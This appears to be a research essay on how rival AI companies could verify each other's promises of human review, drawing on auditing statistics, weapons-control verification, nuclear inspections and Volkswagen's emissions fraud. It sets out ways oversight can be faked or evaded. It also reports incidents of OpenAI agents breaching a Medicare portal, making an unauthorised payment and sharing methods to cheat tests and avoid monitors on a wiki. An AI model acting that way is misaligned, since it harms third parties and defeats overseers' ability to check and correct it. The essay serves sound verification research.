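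Other studies are more favourable to human reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, abandoned their own answer for wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which 6.5% of an AI system's responses contained clinically significant invented details. The cardiologists overseeing the system usually noticed these, and the cardiologists and AI together made fewer errors overall.

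It is reasonable to conclude that skilled people with time and a stake in the result can catch many errors, though how many depends heavily on the task. This makes it harder for Alder to judge Birch's review, because an error could be missed by a reviewer who wasn't reading or by one who read carefully and was fooled.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that they have two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the overseeing that the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial systems without restraining them, because an agency can adopt such a system and answer its critics by pointing to the person overseeing it. When something goes wrong, the operator takes the blame, while the agency and the company that sold the system avoid it.

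Some of Green's own experiments support the first step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes one in which Green and Chen gave participants the files of people awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. Similarly, in an experiment by the EU Policy Lab (2025), about 1,400 bank and human resources staff in Italy and Germany followed a discriminatory AI's advice as often as a fair one's, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination.

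Without Birch's promise to keep humans in the loop, Alder would assume that Birch's agents were running unsupervised and would plan accordingly. If Alder believes the promise and keeps paying for careful review of its own, while Birch's reviewers only click through summaries, the promise has made Alder worse off.

One can accept most of the evidence against human oversight without concluding that oversight is hopeless. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* points out that human operators have corrected machines, and argues that the law should require proof that they can. Walter (2023) similarly proposes using human monitors only where they have been shown to prevent harm in the case at hand. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* supports requiring proof, noting promising examples but also that overseers sometimes introduce errors into correct output.

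Green's own remedy is similar. Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm, and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, before the public approves the system. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether people can oversee machines than about what to assume until someone has tested it. Green's default of requiring evidence first seems safer for rivals, since each has a reason to exaggerate how well its own reviewers do. Alder and Birch would then need to agree on what counts as evidence that the reviews work, as well as on the rule that somebody approves each change.

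### What a headcount can rule out

The easiest evidence to gather is the number of reviewers. If the two companies agree on a minimum of three minutes per change, 10,000 changes a day need 500 hours of review, or about 84 people working six hours each. If Alder's inspectors find only 20 reviewers at Birch, each change can get at most 43 seconds on average, so Birch's claim cannot be true.

This check needs no access to secret code and would have exposed Cigna's system at once. But finding all 84 reviewers would prove only that they have enough time to review the changes, not that they do so carefully. They could spend ten seconds on each of 5,000 changes that Birch is in a hurry to make and almost six minutes on each of the others, and the average would still be three minutes. A frontier company could also easily afford 84 salaries just to look compliant.

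### How many reviews would an auditor have to examine?

To find nominal reviews among genuine ones, an auditor has to look at individual cases. Let *d* be the share of Birch's reviews that are nominal, and *q* the probability that the auditor recognises a nominal review on examining it. A review chosen at random then exposes Birch with probability *dq*. The probability that *n* such reviews all fail to expose it is (1 − *dq*)ⁿ, so the auditor catches at least one nominal review with probability

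1 − (1 − *dq*)ⁿ.

Suppose 5% of the reviews are nominal, which is 500 a day. The result depends mostly on how good the auditor is at recognising them:

| Chance of recognising a nominal review (*q*) | Chance of catching at least one in 60 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 59 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 119 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 598 |

If the auditor spends 15 minutes on each sample, 60 samples take 15 hours and 598 take about 150. A small team could review all 598 in a week or two.

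The greater difficulty is that the formula assumes the auditor never mistakes a genuine review for a nominal one. If the auditor wrongly flags 2% of genuine reviews, a completely honest Birch would collect about 12 flags in a sample of 598. If 5% of Birch's reviews were nominal and the same auditor recognised one in ten of them, Birch would collect about 14. Chance alone moves such counts by three or four, so Alder couldn't tell the two cases apart.

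The natural way to audit review is to pick a change from last week and ask the reviewer what it did and why they approved it, but this is likely to produce false alarms. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each change gets through 120 a day and may have forgotten most of them. The method can also miss nominal review, because a reviewer who never read the change can read it just before the interview, or have an AI system write a convincing comment at the time of approval.

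### Planting errors

An auditor can slip a faulty change into the queue and see whether the reviewer stops it, instead of asking about old reviews. This tests the review as it happens, so the reviewer can't reconstruct it afterwards. If the fault is obvious to anyone who reads the change, a miss is strong evidence that nobody did. Using such faults raises *q* from perhaps 0.1 to nearly 1, so about 60 planted errors would be enough to detect nominal reviews if they make up 5% of the total.

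Alder can learn little from blatant faults about whether reviewers would stop the subtle ones it worries about most. But honest reviewers also miss subtle faults, so a single miss doesn't show that a review was nominal, and the auditor has to compare catch rates. Suppose a trial shows that genuine three-minute reviews catch 40% of a certain kind of planted error, about the rate in the programming experiment, and that nominal reviews catch 5%. Out of 100 planted errors, an honest Birch would catch about 40. If half of its reviews were nominal, it would catch about 22, and Alder would notice the difference. If 5% of its reviews were nominal, it would catch about 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To distinguish 38 from 40 reliably, the auditor would have to plant more than 8,000 errors, or 100 a day for over 80 days.

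Planting subtle errors is therefore a good way to detect a broad collapse in review, but it could easily miss that Birch has quietly stopped reading a few hundred changes a day. One advantage is that Alder needn't judge anybody's motives. The two companies could agree that reviewers must catch at least 30% of a standard set of errors. If Birch's reviewers fell well short, Birch would have broken the agreement, whether the reviewers were careless, overworked or obeying orders.

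The tests may also affect the reviewers. In the programming experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive because the second group had only six people. If the effect holds up, telling reviewers immediately about an error they missed would sharpen their attention, though perhaps not for long, and planting errors close together would make review look better than it usually is.

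Running the tests requires extensive access. The planted changes have to look like the agents' ordinary work, and someone has to remove any that pass review before they reach a training run. Birch's management mustn't know which changes are planted, or it could warn the reviewers. An evaluator working inside the company, such as METR's team at Anthropic, could in principle do this, but it would need permission to tamper with the code the company most wants to protect.

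Even then, a good score might not be the reviewers' own work. In the programming experiment, some participants asked the coding agent to check its own code or to write the tests. A reviewer at Birch could pass each change to an AI model and approve whatever the model approves. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, the automatic classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did, so a reviewer who relied entirely on a model might do better on planted errors than one who read every line. The evaluator could have reviewers take some tests without AI help, but that would measure what they can catch, not whether they read the changes on a normal day.

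## What have attempts to check human control of weapons shown?

Armed forces faced the problem of verifying human control before AI companies did, because the same drone can attack under a person's control or by itself, depending only on its software. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) counts around 40 countries with armed drones. Soldiers mostly operate them remotely, using video and other sensor data to decide what to attack. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human input.

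Armed forces face the same dilemma as Alder and Birch, and like Birch they are tempted to give up human control for speed. A remote operator adds seconds of communication delay and sometimes minutes of thinking time. Altmann notes that against an equally capable enemy, this can mean losing the target or the drone.

### Why inspecting the weapon isn't enough

To find out whether a drone can attack by itself, an inspector would have to examine its control software. Altmann expects armed forces to reject this as much too intrusive. Even if they allowed it and the inspector found nothing, technicians could upload a version that allows autonomous attacks soon afterwards. Altmann therefore calls it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself.

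Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that some remotely controlled weapons would already be able to track, identify and prioritise targets while waiting for a person's "go" signal. Making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as changing a software setting.

A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, since inspectors can see guns, bomb bays and the attachment points for missiles. But Altmann thinks too many countries already own armed drones and won't give them up.

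Gubrud and Altmann's one reason for optimism was that powerful autonomous weapons, such as swarms that attack warships, would probably need long development and testing in autonomous mode, and a large test programme is hard to hide. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that a simple autonomous weapon needs only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. Both can be right, since watching for tests might reveal a swarm programme but would do little to reveal a cheap drone that attacks whatever matches a stored image. Birch's agents are closer to the cheap drone in this respect, because Birch tests them by using them every day.

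### Sealing a record of each attack

Altmann's solution, first developed with Gubrud, is to check for human control after the attack. A treaty would require an accountable person to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, and an international body would check the records. The method relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from the records. A hash changes if the record changes, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it.

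The scheme would work like this:

1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The weapon separately records when it fired. The attacking country keeps both records.
2. A device at the control station computes the hash of the record there and adds the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because anyone may know how its hardware and software work.
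3. Immediately after the attack, the control station sends this code to a second glass box on the weapon. Its presence there shows that the two were in contact. The order must also have an earlier time stamp than the shot.
4. The treaty body collects the codes during inspections or over a secure link. Someone who stole them would learn nothing useful about the attacks.
5. Months later, though probably not much more than a year, the treaty body asks for the original records of some attacks. It chooses them at random or because something looked suspicious, and computes the hashes again. If they match, nobody has altered the records since the boxes sealed them.

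In the 2013 version, the treaty body would ask for records only when it had evidence of a violation. Altmann has since added random requests, which are an improvement because a country can't avoid them by hiding its violations.

The scheme deals well with the conflict between transparency and security. The attacking country reveals nothing during the fighting, but it also can't wait to see which attacks come under suspicion and then fabricate evidence to clear itself. Altmann adds that armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks and that hashing software is widely used.

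### How a country could cheat

A hash makes later changes to a record detectable, but it doesn't show whether the record was true in the first place. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave the command. They aim for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge.

A country that lets its drones choose their own targets could still produce records that appear to show human control. It could seat a soldier at each console and tell them to press "engage" whenever the software marks a target. Every part of the record of this nominal review would be authentic, because a real soldier would have given the command before each shot.

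In a more elaborate fraud, software could send the order without a soldier while the console fed the glass box a video of somebody's hands, filmed earlier or generated by AI. The country would have to supply the false footage almost immediately, because the box seals the record around the time of the attack. But it could prepare the footage in advance and combine it with real images from the drone's camera. Inspectors can check the box for tampering, but that doesn't tell them whether the data it received was real.

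Gubrud and Altmann anticipated part of this problem when they criticised the US Defense Department's rules of the time, which relied on an operator "selecting" the target without making clear what that meant. An operator with only one group of possible targets on the screen might have to move a cursor over it, or might only have to say "go". They suggest that a treaty might require one deliberate action to select an ambiguous target and another to start the attack. They also want the commander to have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire if that information is missing.

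An inspector could check some of this from the recordings. A video that shows what the operator saw, and for how long, is far better evidence than the name and time in Birch's approval log. The operator can hardly have made a careful judgment if the target appeared on the screen two seconds before the order. But even a gap of two minutes wouldn't show whether the operator thought hard or just waited.

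A country could also cheat by keeping no record of some attacks. Suppose it carries out 1,000 attacks in a month through registered consoles and another 50 with unregistered drones. The treaty body would have codes only for the 1,000, so requesting all their records wouldn't reveal the other 50. It would need evidence from the battlefield, such as wreckage or a complaint from the enemy. It could then ask for the code for an attack at that place and time, but the country might reply that a crewed aircraft or an artillery shell had caused the damage.

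Drones that blow themselves up on the target are harder to check because the explosion also destroys the box on board. Altmann suggests that such a drone send its data to the control station before the attack, and that the control station compute both hashes. This would preserve the data, but all the evidence would then pass through equipment that the attacking country runs, with no box from the drone to compare it with.

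The number of weapons matters too. Kallenborn reports that Ukraine and Russia have each built and fielded more than a million drones. The 2013 proposal involves registering every remotely operated weapon and periodically inspecting its glass box. Altmann calls the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. This seems more convincing for large, reusable drones than for cheap, single-use ones.

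The delay exists because live monitoring could give the enemy useful information and get in the way of military action. But it also means a country could fight with autonomous weapons for most of a year before anyone asked to see its first record, and a short war would be over by then. A finding of guilt could still lead to sanctions or make other countries more careful, but it would come too late for the country that faced the weapons to respond in kind.

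Altmann believes that the scheme can check compliance with "an adequate degree of certainty". But it is still a design, and Altmann says that it needs development and testing, and that researchers have yet to study cheating systematically. The scheme seems to protect much better against altered records than against staged ones.

### Looking for signs of a machine

Investigators can also work without the attacker's records by looking for signs that no person could have been in control, as Kallenborn recommends. This requires less cooperation because much of the evidence comes from watching the attack and collecting what is left of the drones.

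Reaction speed is one sign of whether a person controls a weapon. If a drone responds to a new threat much faster than a person could see it, decide and send a command, a machine probably made the decision. A country could hide this by programming its drones to pause before responding, but it would lose some of the speed that made autonomy attractive.

The number of drones can also suggest that humans did not control each strike. If 200 drones hit 200 separate targets within one minute, and the attacker is known to have 20 operators in the area, each operator would have had about six seconds per target, by the same arithmetic as for Birch's reviewers. Kallenborn cautions that the drones may only be following preprogrammed GPS routes. Stronger evidence of autonomy would be drones changing their behaviour when something unexpected happens.

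Investigators can sometimes tell from wreckage whether a drone operated by itself. They may recover flight logs, images and video, and examine the drone's parts. If it has no means of receiving commands, that is strong evidence that it operated by itself. If it lacks the specialised chips that AI software needs, Kallenborn considers that strong evidence that it couldn't have. Finding such a chip proves little, because many drones use one to steer towards a target that a person has chosen.

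Military drones are harder to analyse than commercial ones. They may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators often have no known example to compare them with. Even if investigators recover a complete drone, they might not be able to tell whether a human controlled its attack, because a drone with a radio receiver and an AI chip could have attacked under remote control or autonomously.

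In the best-known case, a United Nations report in March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Türkiye's defence industries, Ismael Demir, denied that the drone had been used in this way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology. Three years later, Altmann wrote only that early models of autonomous weapons "may have been used" in Libya. The capability was not in dispute, but outsiders could not establish how the drone had operated in the alleged attack.

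Kallenborn doesn't expect forensics to stop the use of autonomous weapons completely, and hopes mainly to discourage the worst cases and encourage responsible use. Forensics would probably work best alongside Altmann's method. Altmann, too, lists suspiciously fast reactions, and swarms that would need an unrealistic number of operators, as grounds for requesting records. An innocent country could then use its sealed records to clear itself, which it couldn't do with wreckage the enemy had collected.

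### Nuclear promises that nobody can check

Governments have promised human control of even their most destructive weapons without any verification. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's summary of the meeting. This statement of principle doesn't specify what control requires or how either country would know that the other was exercising it. It also doesn't mention the systems that warn of an attack or advise a leader on how to respond, although a leader with only minutes to decide depends heavily on both.

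In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise of human control, covering actions critical to informing a decision about nuclear weapons as well as those needed to carry it out. That promise also had no means of verification. Two years after the Lima meeting, Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still called for agreements to turn the broad political principle into operational safeguards.

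An older promise, about missile targets, is even closer to Birch's. In the Moscow Declaration of January 14, 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by May 30 their countries would no longer aim strategic nuclear missiles at each other. To do this, they had to change the targets stored in the missiles' computers. Some American missiles couldn't be left without a target, so the United States aimed them at the open ocean. The agreement provided for no inspections, and Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, argued that crews could restore the old targets within seconds. Like Birch's approval step, the target was a setting hidden from outsiders that insiders could quickly change back.

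In 1994, the United States and Russia accepted promises they couldn't check because neither had much to lose if the other cheated. If Russia had secretly kept targets loaded in its missiles, it would have saved a few seconds in a nuclear war, and the United States would still have had its own missiles. Removing the targets also made a missile launched by accident less likely to hit a city, whether or not the other side kept its promise. Announcing the change together helped show that the Cold War was over.

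Much the same is true of the Lima statement. Whatever a rival does, a leader has strong reasons to want people, and preferably the leader personally, to control nuclear weapons. This could change if a government came to believe that a person would respond too slowly to an incoming attack.

Gubrud and Altmann list other rules that states regularly respect although the agreements contain no compliance measures. These include the bans on "dumdum" bullets, on weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect, and on blinding lasers. A likely reason is that an army gains little by using such weapons. Removing human control offers a larger gain, because autonomous weapons could react faster than an enemy's and Birch's agents would no longer have to wait for reviewers.

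These examples show that states will sometimes make and keep unverified promises, but they are weak evidence that states would keep a promise they could gain from breaking. It isn't clear that both sides kept even the 1994 agreement, because outsiders could not have seen a violation.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular kinds of weapon. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that sets out elements for a possible future agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

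The text defines a lethal autonomous weapon system by what it can do. The definition, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. The chair of the talks stressed that neither the system's main function nor the purpose it was designed for matters, according to a United Nations transcript of the final day.

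This helps a verifier, because a country can't escape the definition just by leaving a drone's autonomous mode switched off. But someone has to know what the software can do, and Altmann thinks inspectors can't establish that in advance. Another difficulty, raised in EJIL: Talk!, is that different parts of a network of sensors, computers and weapons may find, confirm and attack each target. It may therefore be impossible to say beforehand which combination counts as the weapon, and an inspector would then have no fixed list of things to inspect.

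The text also calls for human judgement and control. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a detailed draft from December, shows what negotiators had in mind. (The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, or GGE on LAWS, conducted the talks.) Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. They should ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its mission without human intervention, and that someone can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. They should also train operators and try to reduce automation bias.

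Under that draft, each state would review the legality of its own weapons and investigate its own incidents. It could voluntarily tell others how it conducts its reviews, "bearing in mind national security considerations". The draft contains no international verification, and has no inspections, treaty body or sealed records.

The chair's account of the adopted text gives no sign that negotiators added any verification measures. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week after the agreement, the chair lists the text's main subjects as the definition, the application of the laws of war, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) hadn't proposed adding verification either. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of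 Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It did support a requirement in the draft that a weapon's operation be traceable, which could help investigators if states ever agreed to let them in.

Several governments wanted to keep their discretion. Russia said at the preparatory meeting that each state should decide on the specific forms and methods of human control. Türkiye stated for the record that it didn't read the text as requiring constant direct human control or the sharing of source code. Late changes had also weakened the text. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before the agreement, the chair explains that one paragraph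 was removed because states couldn't agree on how binding its wording should be. Austria regretted the loss and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Rules on how states make weapons aren't always easy to verify, but inspectors can at least visit factories.

In October, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to draft a new protocol. According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), the proposal contained no specific prohibitions or restrictions but would have had negotiators build on the September text.

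The decision was up to the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from November 16 to 20. Midway through, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference did not agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The outcome left open whether any future measures would be binding.

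So verification didn't stop the talks. Altmann had already found it striking in 2024 that verifiability played so small a part in the debate, because governments had often used it as a reason, or a pretext, to reject earlier treaties. One explanation is that negotiators treat autonomous weapons mainly as a question of the laws of war, which often have no inspection system. Another is that states that oppose binding rules don't need to argue about how to check them.

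### "A human makes the final decision"

People may learn little about a particular attack from a general assurance of human control. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, provides an example. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

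Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). These statements are compatible, since the first describes how people are supposed to use the system and the second concerns what happened on one occasion. Unsurprisingly, a supplier lacks access to military records. But if the model's developer can't tell what it did in a particular attack, a rival government would have even less information.

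The cause of the strike remains in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By November 26, nearly nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings, so the public had no official account of what the people and the software had each contributed.

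### What AI companies could borrow

Alder and Birch could use sealed records more easily than an army could. At the end of each day, Birch could compute one hash of its whole review log, including the code changes, what the reviewers saw and how long they spent, and give the hash to an evaluator. A year later, when the code was less sensitive, the evaluator could ask for the log. If Birch had added even one fake review since then, the log wouldn't match the original hash.

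As with weapons, this wouldn't stop Birch from staging reviews while making the record. The delay might also harm Alder more, since a year of faster research could give Birch a lead that Alder couldn't close. An evaluator already working inside Birch could read the records sooner, which an army at war would be unlikely to allow.

Superhuman speed would also help show that no human had reviewed a change, but only to someone who could see the work. If Birch's agents proposed, approved and installed a change within four seconds, no engineer had read it. From outside, Alder would see only that Birch's models were improving quickly, which better ideas or more chips could explain equally well.

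The biggest difference is that people outside the attacking force can often see an attack. It happens at a certain place and time, may leave a crater and wreckage, and gives the victims a reason to demand an explanation. The treaty body can therefore ask about an attack it has no record of. A change to Birch's training code leaves no trace outside the company, so if Birch kept it out of the log, Alder wouldn't know to ask about it.

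The enemy also collects drones that crash or get shot down. Birch never loses an agent on Alder's territory.

Some decisions inside a company are hard to hide, as attacks are. Someone monitoring the data centre would probably notice a large training run, for instance. If Alder and Birch promised that a named person would approve each such run after reading a summary of the code changes, an evaluator who noticed a run could ask for the sealed record of its approval. A missing record would be suspicious, as it would be after an attack. The companies would have a much better chance of verifying that promise, but it would cover only a handful of decisions a year, and the other 10,000 changes a day would be as hard to check as before.

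## How long would cheating go unnoticed?

Suppose that on March 1 Birch stops reviewing the 1,000 changes a day that it most wants to speed up. On March 2 the company looks the same from outside. Before Alder can respond, four things have to happen, and each takes time:

1. The missing review has an effect that someone could notice, such as faster progress or a serious bug.
2. Someone notices the effect and collects evidence of it.
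3. Someone works out that the cause is less oversight, and not a better model or more chips.
4. The people who can respond agree on what to do.

Together these make up the detection lag. No AI company is known to have secretly broken such a promise to a rival, so nobody has measured the whole lag. But nuclear inspectors have long set targets for a similar lag, and accidents at OpenAI and a fraud at Volkswagen show how long some of the parts can take.

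### Nuclear inspectors have a clock

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It bases the timing of its inspections on how long a country would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The amount it worries about, called a significant quantity, is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency's 2001 safeguards glossary gives these conversion times and goals for detection:

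| Diverted material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The agency can allow itself longer in a country where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material.

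In the first row, the goal only loosely matches the conversion time. A country with plutonium metal could finish the bomb's parts in ten days, and inspectors might not arrive for another three weeks. Inspectors have slightly more time than the table suggests, because the conversion times leave out transporting the material and assembling the bomb. Still, the goals have a physical basis. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives the same conversion times, although the agency now plans its inspections country by country.

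Alder can't set an inspection schedule for Birch in this way. No particular number of unreviewed changes is a significant quantity, since one could do lasting damage and 10,000 might do none. The conversion time isn't fixed either. Birch's breakout time depends on how much faster it works without review, and plausible guesses range from three months to five years. Alder might therefore need to check every few weeks or only once a year. The right interval could also change with each new model, because better agents may gain more from working unsupervised.

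The IAEA also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a country takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up. Birch's partial defection resembles the second. Inspectors can catch a country that takes 8 kilograms in 100 small thefts, because its stock ends up 8 kilograms short. But skipping human reviews doesn't deplete a stock, so if Birch fabricates an approval for each skipped review, its totals will balance at the end of the year.

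### What OpenAI's accidents show

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order the emails and text messages tabled in parliament, which show what happened in the time that followed.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened, following a review that covered billions of agent runs. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and used an address for tips from the public. Staff there saw the message after a day and a half and took four more days to confirm the weakness. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, about three months after the breach. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*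 (Coker, 2026) reported the government's public disclosure on September 24. Four days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and its handling of the response.

So most of the delay occurred inside OpenAI, which had to find the evidence and took a month to pass it on. OpenAI could easily identify the culprit because it had the agent's records, but Alder would have no such records of Birch's agents.

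The delay in the Medicare case was not unusual. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 incidents of misbehaving agents by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The four most recently added all happened in June, and OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September. In one, an agent made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet on June 26, which OpenAI discovered in September.

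The list includes only incidents that OpenAI has found, so the typical delay may be longer than it suggests. But OpenAI published an incident from October 6 within ten days. By then it had extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. One case is weak evidence, but it is consistent with companies finding problems sooner when they look for them.

These were accidents, so they are an imperfect guide to deliberate cheating. The lag could be shorter for deliberate cheating, because dozens of people may know on the first day if Birch's managers order engineers to stop reviewing changes, whereas an accident can go undiscovered because nobody at the company knows about it. But the lag could also be longer. OpenAI searched its own records and eventually emailed the victim, and a company cheating on purpose would do neither. There would also be no victim like Services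 Australia with its own reason to investigate.

In one of the incidents, OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers, to share ways of cheating on tests and avoiding human monitors. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it on September 4. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

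Two outside researchers had found the activity in late August by searching the open web for signs of stray agents. They counted more than 15,000 edits. TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* explains that the link to OpenAI was partly inferred. About half the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. But anyone can put "OpenAI" in a username, and Microsoft has many other customers.

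The researchers could at least read what the agents had written. Their discovery is encouraging for Alder because it shows that outsiders with no special access can sometimes find what a company hasn't disclosed. But the edits didn't show how much human review OpenAI's agents were getting, even after everyone accepted that those agents had made them.

### How Volkswagen's cheating came out

Volkswagen's case is a better guide to deliberate cheating. From model year 2009, its diesel cars in the United States contained software that recognised an official emissions test. The software checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to a notice of violation from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on September 18, 2015. If these matched a test, the car ran its full pollution controls. On the road, the car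 emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official tests for years. Then researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in several diesel cars and measured the exhaust while driving on ordinary roads. In May 2014 they reported that two Volkswagen models had emitted far more than the law allowed. They found this without reading the cars' software, by measuring pollution in conditions that the software was not programmed to treat as a test.

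Even then, regulators needed more than 15 months to establish the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it announced a recall of about 500,000 cars that was supposed to fix them. California's regulator tested the fix in May 2015 and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted cheating on September 3, after it became clear that regulators wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The EPA issued its notice 15 days later.

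Collecting the evidence took about six years from the first sales, attribution took more than a year, and the first formal response took two weeks. Attribution was slow even though the regulators could test as many cars as they liked and keep new ones off the market, and Alder has no comparable power over Birch.

A road test for human review would have to measure Birch's ordinary work at a time Birch couldn't predict, and the result would have to depend strongly on whether people were reviewing changes. Planted errors come closest, if an evaluator inside the company can insert them without warning. Alder could also examine Birch's released models for defects that a careful reviewer should have caught, much as the researchers measured exhaust instead of reading code.

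But anyone can buy and drive a Volkswagen, while nobody outside Birch can get its training code. The signal would probably be weaker too. Emissions many times the legal limit are hard to explain away, but a few more defects or 25% more output could have many innocent causes.

### An example of attribution

Suppose Alder tracks how much Birch achieves each month, perhaps by counting improvements to its released models. Alder initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Birch has dropped review. It estimates that jumps in output happen in 60% of months if Birch is cheating and 30% if it isn't, because better models and new ideas also raise output.

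A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. A jump is twice as likely if Birch is cheating, so it doubles the odds to 2 to 9, which is an 18% chance. After *k* jumps in a row, the chance that Birch is cheating is

2ᵏ ÷ (2ᵏ + 9).

Three jumps in a row bring it to 47%, and seven bring it to 93%. It takes eight to pass 95%.

But eight months would be unusually quick. A cheating Birch produces a jump in only six months out of ten on average, so the chance of eight in a row is under 2%. Each month without a jump is evidence of honesty and multiplies the odds that Birch is cheating by 4/7. If six months in every ten have a jump, Alder's estimate of the chance that Birch is cheating is 43% after ten months, 84% after 20 and 97% after 30. The average wait to pass 95% is between 27 and 30 months. If dropping review made Birch 25% faster, its breakout time would be 24 months, so it would typically have its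 decisive lead before Alder was sure.

The calculation assumes that the months are independent, meaning that once we know whether Birch is cheating, a jump in one month doesn't make a jump in the next more likely. That is doubtful, because if Birch's researchers find a better training method in March, output may jump in March, April and May. The three jumps would then be little stronger evidence of cheating than one, and Alder's estimate should stay near 18% instead of rising to 47%.

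The 60% and 30% are also guesses, and progress in AI could make the 30% out of date. If honest companies had jumps in 50% of months because everyone's models were improving quickly, Alder would need 29 jumps in a row to pass 95%.

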